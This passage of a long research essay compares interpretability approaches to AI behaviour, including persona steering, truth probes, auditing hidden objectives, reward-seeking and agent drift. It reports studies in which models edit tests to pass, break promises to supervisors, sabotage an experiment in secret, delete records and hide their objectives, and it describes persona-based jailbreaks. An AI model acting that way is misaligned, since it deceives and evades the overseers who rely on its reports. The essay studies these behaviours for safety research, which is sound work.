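Here b is the starting point, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a and γ set how much each of them counts. The exponent makes every further example count for a little less. The character becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, it takes 16 examples to tip the model into the character. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces that to 4, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 36. Near the tipping point, a few more examples or slightly stronger steering can change the model's behavior abruptly.

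The researchers tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. They showed the model up to 128 examples of how a persona would reply, then asked whether it would make various statements. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's probabilities at the others. The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. For the tipping points, the correlation was 0.97. The formula describes average behavior and allows for only two hypotheses. It also breaks down when the steering is very strong, and in some other models steering had no clear effect.

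The formula does not fit Lampinen and colleagues' result, in which steering changed sign after the chakra conversation. With a fixed value of a, steering would add the same amount to the log odds in every conversation. Context would move a model along a direction without changing what the direction means, and mechanists would have little to worry about. A difference between the two experiments may explain the conflict. Bigelow and colleagues made each vector for one persona, and every example in the context was evidence for that persona. Lampinen and colleagues took a direction from general science questions and applied it to questions about chakras, after a conversation that had changed what the model would say about them.

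### Moving away from the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far conversations move a model from its default character, the helpful assistant. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over each role's answers. As with persona vectors, the axis is a difference between averages:

assistant axis = mean activation (default assistant) − mean activation (all roles)

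Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on other identities. When asked to act as an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally still named Alibaba as its developer, but with steering it described itself as born in São Paulo.

The researchers then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant when the subject was coding or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, though nobody was trying to make them misbehave. Emotional disclosure and pressure to reflect on their own inner workings caused the drift, while practical questions and well-defined tasks kept them close to the assistant.

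The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the model's previous answer. The reading therefore seems to reflect what the user has just written more than a lasting state of the model, although the user's message also depends on the conversation so far.

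Lu and colleagues tested what the position predicts by asking a model to play a role and answer a harmless question, then making a harmful request, such as for help with a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied with the harmful request. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful answers very rarely followed answers close to the assistant end. At the other end, compliance depended heavily on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model complied more often as the demon, so the axis can show that a model has left its usual character but not which character it has taken up.

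The researchers also used the axis to hold models in place. If v is the axis and τ a typical reading for the assistant, activation capping replaces the activations h with

h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

This leaves h unchanged when its reading is above τ and raises the reading to τ when it is below. Capping several layers at once cut by nearly 60% the harmful responses to requests that relied on a persona, without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

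A coding agent that edits a test might not stand out on this axis, because coding kept the models close to the assistant and an agent can overstate its success while sounding like an ordinary assistant.

### Changed meaning or a badly fitted probe

Contextualists can take Lampinen and colleagues' experiment as a demonstration of their view. The weights, the question and the answer were the same, but the reading changed sign because of what came earlier in the conversation. The reading resembles the word in Pepper's sentence, whose meaning depends on the words around it. If contextualists are right, nobody can say what a direction represents without also saying in which contexts.

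*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines a feature as linearly represented only relative to a particular place in the network and a particular distribution of inputs. A probe that works on short factual questions therefore supports a claim about those questions, and extending the claim to long conversations requires further evidence.

Mechanists can accept that definition and attribute the reversal to the probe. The reversal is consistent with the argument that the present state screens off the past, because the cache contains the conversation and the state as a whole is different. They can say that the model may still represent the truth about chakras somewhere, and that the researchers picked a direction that matches it only in some contexts. The opposite-day training ruled out one such direction but not all of them. Someone playing opposite day knows the right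 answer and says the reverse, whereas the character in the chakra conversation seems to mean what it says. A direction for "what the current speaker holds to be true" would therefore pass the opposite-day test, but its readings would still reverse in the chakra conversation. They would also switch back and forth in the argument between two copies and barely change in response to a story.

A probe can easily depend on the prompts used to build it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions for whether a model is being tested, using ten open models of at most 7 billion parameters. Only the wording that presented the tasks as a test or as normal use varied. Directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Directions from different wordings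 had a cosine of only 0.37. Using more wordings would therefore improve such a probe, while more tasks would hardly help.

Evidence also suggests that a truth probe can still work when a model is role-playing. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false statements that the figure would have believed, for instance that light travels through an invisible ether, with false statements on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. With a suitable prompt, the model took on the figure's identity in every test. The probe rated the figure's own errors as slightly more true than the other false statements, but still close to them and on the false side. This held whether the statement appeared in the user's turn or the model's.

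Several differences between the two studies could explain their results. They used different models and probes. Sturgeon and colleagues set up most characters with a description or a list of biographical facts, while Gemma's context contained several turns in which the model had apparently made the false claims itself. Gemma was also less reliable on chakras than on general facts to begin with (77.8% against 99.0%), and a conversation may more easily reverse what a model represents weakly.

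A probe can remain reliable through a long conversation. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for four states, such as focus and impulsivity, by instructing models to adopt one extreme or the other. From the second turn to the tenth, the probes distinguished the extremes by a statistically significant margin in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and state, though they became slightly less sensitive for two of the states.

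Some mechanists want to replace fixed directions with methods that take time into account. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, criticize the sparse autoencoder, a popular tool that describes each activation as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training treats every token separately, as if the concepts present at one token had no bearing on those at the next. In the models they examined, however, the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variation in an activation. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation in two:

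activation = part predictable from earlier activations + new part

In stories, the predictable part grouped tokens by the event they belonged to, while sparse autoencoders mostly grouped them by word. On Park and colleagues' task, the predictable part clearly showed how the words were arranged. Editing the predictable part changed the model's next word as expected for four of the nine positions, while editing the other methods' versions never had the expected effect. The method worked less well in a deep layer, and it still assumes that the new parts are independent of each other.

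Lubana and colleagues did not apply this approach to truth, so nobody knows whether it would reveal that a factuality reading has reversed. The approach is partly contextualist, since it interprets an activation in light of what came before. But it does so using the model's own earlier activations, which a mechanist counts as internal state.

### Refitting the probe inside the conversation

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train new probes on the conversations that reversed the old probe's readings. Sturgeon and colleagues did something similar for their fine-tuned models, because further training can rotate the direction that marks truth. For characters set up by a prompt, they used the original probe because the weights had not changed. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that unchanged weights are not enough to justify reusing a probe.

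Researchers could begin by saving a conversation and putting each test question to a separate copy of it, so that no question affects the next. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) uses this design to study models that have adopted a false answer under pressure. It also replaces the passage that triggered the error with matched neutral text, which helps separate the effect of the content from that of a longer context.

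The choice of questions matters even more. After the chakra conversation, Gemma got every chakra question wrong, so a new probe trained at that point on the real facts could score perfectly by learning to reverse whatever the character believes. The test needs both true and false statements among those the character would accept and among those it would reject, all on the same topic. Sturgeon and colleagues' historical statements already come in these four kinds. A control with shuffled labels, like the one in *When Context Changes* (2026), would show how well a probe can do when there is nothing to learn.

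One probe should be trained on a single conversation and tested on new questions in that conversation, and another should be trained on many conversations with different topics and wordings and tested on new conversations. If the second probe works where Lampinen and colleagues' probe reversed, the model had a stable representation of truth all along that their probe missed, as mechanists suspect. If only the first probe works, and its direction changes when it is trained on a different conversation, contextualists are right that a direction has no fixed meaning. Mechanists could still look for a rule that derives the right direction from the rest of the state. If neither probe works, the model may no longer distinguish what is true from what its character believes, at least not in a way that a linear probe can detect.

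A successful probe would also have to pass a steering test, because a representation that researchers can decode may not affect the model's behavior. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction should change the model's answers in the same way before and after the chakra conversation.

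## What training history adds to an inspection of the finished model

Unlike a conversation, training changes a model's weights, and contextualists think an inspector needs to know how training changed them. Nobody can work out from the weights how a model would respond to every text, so the dispute is about whether, in practice, knowing what training rewarded, and under which instructions, helps an inspector find dispositions that examining the finished model would miss.

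### The same answers under another instruction

Training a model to write insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model also behaves badly in situations unrelated to code. Developers can try to prevent this with inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction to produce the bad behavior, and they leave that instruction out when they use the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) trained models on insecure code with a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the context) that read "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models showed no emergent misalignment when they were then given no system prompt, or one that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Contextualists can argue that the instruction changed what the code was an example of, so that the model learned to give insecure code when told to be malicious, instead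 of learning to give it to users who hadn't asked for it.

The inoculated models had still learned to misbehave. Tan and colleagues easily brought the misalignment back with the prompt "You are evil". "You write insecure code" did so to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had an effect. A tester who used only ordinary prompts would have found nothing wrong, but one who had seen the training data would have known to try prompts about evil and about code.

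Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, tests a theory of how this works. In outline, training under an instruction moves the model's behavior under that instruction toward the level of a trait that training favors. Its behavior without the instruction moves by a roughly constant fraction, k, of that amount:

change without the instruction ≈ k × (level that training favors − level the instruction already produces)

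Suppose k is 0.5 and training favors a brevity of 8 out of 10. If the instruction alone produces a 7, training makes the model's ordinary answers only half a point briefer. If the instruction produces a 10, training makes them one point less brief.

Wichers and colleagues split 3,372 instructions evenly between training and evaluation. When they trained a model to give playful, brief answers while asking it to be brief, it became almost as playful as it would have without the request but hardly any briefer. In another case, the request produced more of a trait than training favored. The theory predicts that training will reduce the trait in such cases.

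Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, studied reward hacking in a setting closer to how companies train their models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite it as evidence that rewarding unintended behavior can cause emergent misalignment. They explain that inoculation prompting partly prevents this because the instruction narrows the gap between what developers intend and what they reward. They add that inoculated models can still generalize badly, as Jan Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026.

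Suppose developers reward two copies of the coding agent for the same edits to the same tests, but tell one copy to fix the code honestly and the other to make the tests pass by any means. Training strengthens disobedience in the first copy and obedience in the second, and a list of the rewarded edits would not show the difference. This is the strongest evidence for the contextualist claim that the function of an act depends on its circumstances. But the two copies would also end up with different weights, so the example doesn't show that the history contains anything the weights lack.

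### Traits that spread without a reward

Training can also strengthen a trait that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω·Δs)

Here, s measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which one training step changes the probability of that response. The first term is the covariance of s and ω, which is positive when training favors responses that show the trait. Suppose 20% of responses flatter the user, and one step makes each of these 1.2 times as likely. The others must become 0.95 times as likely for the probabilities to add up to 1. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so flattery rises from 20% to 24%, whether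 or not the reward had anything to do with flattery.

The second term covers changes in how strongly the same response shows the trait. It is zero for traits researchers can judge from the text alone, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It may not be zero for traits they measure in activations, because training can rotate the direction that represents a trait. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem by training only the layers above the one they measured.

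They tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right across training runs, from 10% to 90% of the time. They then measured whether the model's answer changed with the suggestion when they replaced one wrong suggestion with another. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

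The reward rule was the same in every run, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the rule alone. A suggestion that is right half the time is better than a blind guess among four options, which probably explains why following it increased the reward. An inspector who knew how often the suggestions in the training data were right would think of testing the model with wrong ones.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what will earn reward.

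*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to a similar hypothesis. A trick that suits one environment earns reward only there, while thinking about what the grader wants can earn reward in every environment. In the toy model, such reasoning can outcompete these tricks even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is, the more diversity it needs, and the threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

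Such a prediction needs no access to a finished model's activations. A developer could use it to decide which models to examine for reward-seeking, or to change the training before the trait appears.

### Four versions of o3

It is hard to tell from ordinary behavior whether a real training run produces reward-seeking. If the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, rewards what the developers intend, a model disposed to seek high scores acts just like one disposed to pursue the developers' aims. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader.

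Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what the grader and users want, not how any model behaves, so the copies had no described behavior to imitate.

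Early attempts that changed beliefs about only one party had failed. A model that learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks may use them because it supposes that users like them too. Setting the two parties against each other removes this ambiguity. The researchers then computed

gap = logit R(grader prefers the style) − logit R(other party prefers it)

where R is the share of answers in that style and logit gives its log odds. If 80% of one copy's answers and 50% of the other's use the style, the gap is log 4 − log 1, or about 1.4. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

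The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, covering three harmless choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law.

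On average across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early versions to the late ones, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so a general increase in responsiveness to the documents cannot alone explain the trend. The trend was weaker and less certain on some evaluations.

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other set reversed this. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

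| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second test, which gave the models an incentive to falsify regulatory reports. However, all this evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. The fine-tuning may also have had other effects, since both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew its attention to honesty.

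The experiment resembles a functional analysis of the coding agent, since the researchers changed a consequence, or at least the model's belief about it, and checked whether the behavior changed too. They did not need o3's training data, and each saved version's response is a fact about that version's weights. But they knew which belief to change because they knew that graders had shaped o3, and they used the saved versions to show that the tendency had grown during training.

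They also tested two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Both had earned rewards for passing tests and, like our coding agent, had learned to edit the test files. On one choice of coding style, gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. Kimi K2.5 shifted by 2 points before and 15 after. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught the models to respond to the grader's wishes more generally. Someone who looked only for edited tests would miss this.

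### What different histories leave behind

Mechanists have the same reply to all of these experiments. If two training histories produce models that behave differently, the models' weights must differ, so an inspector with good enough tools should be able to find the difference without knowing either history.

Højmark and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's system cards that support this. Probes showed that Claude Fable 5 represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to hack, and this difference grew during training. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

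Fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves particularly clear traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found strong biases in fine-tuned models' activations and used simple tools to infer the subject of the fine-tuning from them. Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning requires a copy of the earlier model, which is also part of the training history, though much easier to work with than the training data.

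Some facts about training, such as unrewarded attempts, may leave no trace in the weights. Others are hard to recover because they concern the reward rather than the model. Two models might follow wrong suggestions equally often, one because its grader rewarded agreement and the other because the suggestions in its training data were usually right. Their weights might differ in a way that reveals the cause, but an inspector would probably have to compare models with each kind of training to recognize the difference.

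### Auditing a planted objective

Researchers can test the mechanist reply by giving a model a hidden objective and asking auditors to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced such a model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoders on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had the same kind of training.

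The model's objective is to do whatever it predicts a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, will rate highly. It first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all such programs, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. To succeed, an auditor must discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit flaws in reward models, not just that it has these habits.

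Earlier successes on this task depended on access to the model's training data. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that AI agents could complete the audit with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose training data left out the Oxford documents. The successful autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents.

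Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general text that did not include those documents. They gave different sets of tools to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original audit. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without seeing any training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the verbalizer's text, which described this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but didn't reliably help the agents succeed.

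Access to more of the training data didn't always help. Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. Agents with data from every stage did worse, apparently because they expected the problem to come from later training and searched mostly there. The natural language autoencoder improved the results of the second group but not the first.

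This is good evidence for the mechanist, with some qualifications. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford documents. An auditor who has the weights can make such a copy without the training data, but the method may draw on what the copy knows as well as on the activations it reads. The results also depended on the choice of layer, since an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but never reward models. Finally, the method helped agents explain the model's habits but did not significantly increase the number they found.

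### Objectives that nobody planted

The audited model had read an explicit account of the flaws it later learned to exploit. A coding agent that starts editing tests because the edits earn reward may never have read such an account. It can learn from the reward without representing that passing tests earned the reward. A verbalizer might then describe the agent's goal of making the tests pass but not where that goal came from.

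Planted objectives may also be easier to find because researchers usually create them with narrow training, which leaves the clear traces that Minder and colleagues found. Højmark and colleagues similarly note that the models they trained to please a known party probably learned surface patterns rather than deep preferences. Finding a planted objective is therefore weak evidence of how often the same tools would miss one that arose on its own.

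Anthropic's researchers used both activations and training data to trace one unplanned behavior to its source. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbalizer's text mentioned Russian before the model switched languages, and suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in one prompt, the model still answered in Russian. They then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers still in the original language.

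The activations showed what the model was reacting to, and the training data showed why it had come to react that way, which Dretske would call the structuring cause. Without the data, an inspector could have predicted many of the switches, and perhaps suppressed them with steering, but would not have known which training examples to fix.

People outside the company that trained a model can rarely take that last step. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios can make a model more truthful and better behaved in general. They didn't know the details of OpenAI's environments and data, so they made their own. They reproduced the main results with gpt-oss-20b but got much weaker ones with other models. They suspect that their data weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less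 room to improve. OpenAI's data would help decide between these explanations.

An outside auditor who has only published weights is in the same position as the agents that had no training data to search.

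## Whether one moment's state predicts a long agent trajectory

Even someone with a model's weights and all its training data would struggle to predict what an agent will do over a long task. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps, and almost every one brings in something new, such as a file's contents or a test result. Knowing the present state makes the past unnecessary for prediction only until new input arrives, so for an agent that argument covers one action at a time. The agent's own actions also affect the next input. If it edits a test at step 30, it will probably see the test pass at step 31, and it may come across its own edit again at step 90.

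### Two agents with the same first step

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of deviating from its instructions at each of 200 steps, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one deviation is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

and the expected number of deviations is 200 × 0.01 = 2. A rate that looks negligible in a test of one step makes a clean run unusual.

A second agent also starts at 1%, but its first deviation raises the rate to 20% for the rest of the task. It is exactly as likely as the first agent to finish without deviating, because the two differ only after a deviation. The expected number of deviations is much higher, though. If we count zero for runs without a deviation, an average of 113.4 steps remain after the first one, so

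expected deviations ≈ 0.87 + 0.2 × 113.4 ≈ 23.5

The second agent's runs also vary more. We should expect 38 further deviations if it first deviates at step 10, but only two if it first deviates at step 190.

At the first step, both agents have a 1% chance of deviating, so a probe that perfectly predicted that chance would give the same reading for both. Their weights must differ, but the activations at the first step need not show how either agent would respond to its own deviation. The direct way to tell the agents apart is to put a deviation into the context and see how each one responds.

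### What one accepted cheat does

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a file that listed their teammates' earlier submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted each one. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file held only honest work.

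One variant presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, which closely resembles the second agent's situation in the example above. Agents copied the cheat in 72 of 84 cases, compared with all 84 when the same cheat appeared to come from a teammate.

Vaid also changed the label on a cheat while leaving the code alone, much as a functional analysis changes one consequence at a time. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Acceptance evidently works as a kind of permission, but the cheat also shows agents code that passes a test no honest solution can pass.

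The effect mostly stayed within the conversation where it began. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty file, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The weights never changed, so the context must have carried the tendency from one problem to the next, and little of it passed through the notes.

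Where only the label in the file differed, agents had no information about it until they opened the file, so no earlier reading of their activations could have distinguished an agent about to find an accepted cheat from one about to find a rejected cheat. A reading taken afterwards might help. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, Vaid used a probe scaled so that an agent working alone scored 0 and an agent with explicit permission to cheat scored 1. The score was 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels, although the margins of error overlapped.

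Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when its context showed a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. How much a context changes an agent's tendencies is therefore a property of the model, as mechanists would expect, but Vaid discovered it by supplying the context.

### Beliefs and goals that move during a task

An agent's tendencies can also shift when nobody has cheated. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after a long task, recording both their stated positions and their choice of tools in small tasks where each tool implied a position. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its tool choices. After only reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated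 political positions and 23.3% of its tool choices.

The models' stated positions did not reliably show how much their actions had changed. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions shifted mostly in the early rounds, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation grew. After doing web research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its tool choices. It is also hard to tell which parts of a text will cause a shift. When Geng and colleagues blacked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, the shift did not consistently shrink.

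Goal drift is an agent's departure from its instructed objective as a task goes on. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 coding requests in random order and a rule to follow throughout. In one condition, the rule favored speed over security, while comments in the code argued for the opposite. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request, so checking only its first piece of work would not have revealed the drift. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the rule. GPT-5 mini's violations consisted of adding security checks, which many users would welcome. It drifted much less when the rule favored security and the comments favored speed.

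GPT-5 mini also resisted drift in another setting. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), agents managed a simulated stock portfolio for profit while messages pressed them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted and seven newer models, including GPT-5 mini, hardly did. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure on their own, now drifted too, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 returned to the original goal. Qwen and Gemini therefore had a tendency to drift that appeared when they inherited another agent's history but not during 30 steps of their own work.

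A short test of obedience did not predict these results. Menon and colleagues gave models a user message whose goal contradicted the one in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, yet it was more prone to drift in several of the long simulations.

The same model can act very differently across runs of the same scenario. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) simulated an AI laboratory that goes ahead with an experiment despite the agent's objections. In 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment 11 times, interfered openly eight times and complied once. In one run of another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors and deleted the record of a suspicious payment, but then refused to falsify the minutes of a board meeting. In a second run it refused at the start, and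 in a third it helped at first and later warned the investors. Another model played the people in these scenarios, so small early differences could lead to different messages later.

### Different routes to the same result

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, warn that success can hide differences of this kind. They imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by finding shared interests and the other by making threats. Behavioral scientists call it equifinality when different processes lead to the same outcome. A score that records only the discount would be the same for both negotiators.

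Their remedy is the perturbation test, which changes the environment in a controlled way to separate strategies that normally produce the same result. In one of their examples, about walking robots, simple controllers that repeat a fixed rhythm can compete on the usual benchmarks with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. When researchers add noise to the sensors, the trained controllers get much worse, while the simple ones keep working because they don't use the sensors.

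For the two agents in the arithmetic example, the right perturbation is a planted deviation. Over the next 50 steps, we would expect the second agent to deviate about ten times and the first about once every two runs. Menon and colleagues use handovers to apply the same idea to drift.

Cherep and colleagues see such tests as a complement to interpretability, and mechanists have no reason to object, since someone with the weights can plant the deviation and also read the activations that follow. Mechanists hope to go further and predict the rest of a trajectory from activations without staging each possibility.

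### How far ahead activations predict

Forecasting the rest of a single response is easier, because no new input arrives while the model writes it. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a task with no surprises. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a fully visible maze. Probes recovered a rough map, the location of the goal and plans several moves long. The plans reached further ahead in activations from before the model reasoned about its next move, while activations from afterwards were more informative about the next move itself. So how far ahead a reading predicts can depend on when in a step researchers take it.

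Real software projects are less orderly. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), Silva, Tu and Monperrus studied two open models on 1,231 programming tasks, with a median of 52 steps per run. They trained some probes to predict whether the current code would pass its tests, and others to predict whether the code would pass some number of steps later. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random passing case above a random failing one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows approximate results for the better-performing layers of one model, Laguna-XS.2.

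| Steps ahead | First set of tasks | Second set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

This is the longest forecast that probes have achieved for coding agents in these studies, but it may have required less prediction than it appears to. Agents typically made only two edits in a run, so the code was probably often unchanged 25 steps later. A probe that recognized only whether the current code was correct would then also score above chance at predicting whether the later code was correct. Silva and colleagues also note that they did not test whether the agents use the information the probes found.

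Another explanation is that probes recognize hard tasks. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on small models could predict from the first round of a shopping or crafting game whether the agent would eventually fail. Using these predictions to stop runs early cut the generated text by up to 60%, with a target of letting 90% of the runs that would have succeeded continue. But the predictions may work because some tasks are too hard for the agent, whatever it does in a particular run.

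*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent solves one task in nine out of ten attempts and another in only one out of ten. A predictor that is given only the identity of the task gets an AUC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either task, it gives every run the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

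They then applied this distinction to some of Silva and colleagues' trajectories, which include ten attempts at each task. They used probes on activations from the first ten turns to try to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task by the same model. The average AUC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. A small early signal could still exist, but for Laguna-XS.2 the researchers could rule out an AUC of about 0.55 or higher.

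Prediction improved later in a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used features of the transcript instead of activations, and their AUC within tasks rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten on one set of agents. Across 17 models, stronger agents' failures were harder to predict than weaker agents'. The early state seems to contain a good deal of information about the task but very little that a linear probe can use to predict how this attempt will turn out. The earlier forecasts of chatbot answers also relied heavily on information about the prompt.

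An agent's disposition to cheat might be easier to read than its tendency to fail. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) fine-tuned models on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples, then placed the models in a text-based household game with extra actions such as choosing an easy grader. A reading taken at one step predicted, with an AUC of 0.77, whether the next action would exploit the scoring. For bad actions of any kind, the AUC was only 0.57, rising to 0.67 when the researchers added the model's uncertainty and facts about the situation. These additions did not improve the AUC for exploits, of which there were only 184.

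A Qwen model trained only on reward-hacking examples had the highest average reading but exploited the scoring less than one trained on an even mixture. Wilhelm and Kao interpret a high reading as a sign of a latent state that leads to an exploit only when the environment offers the opportunity. On this view, the reading indicates a disposition but not whether the condition that triggers it will occur.

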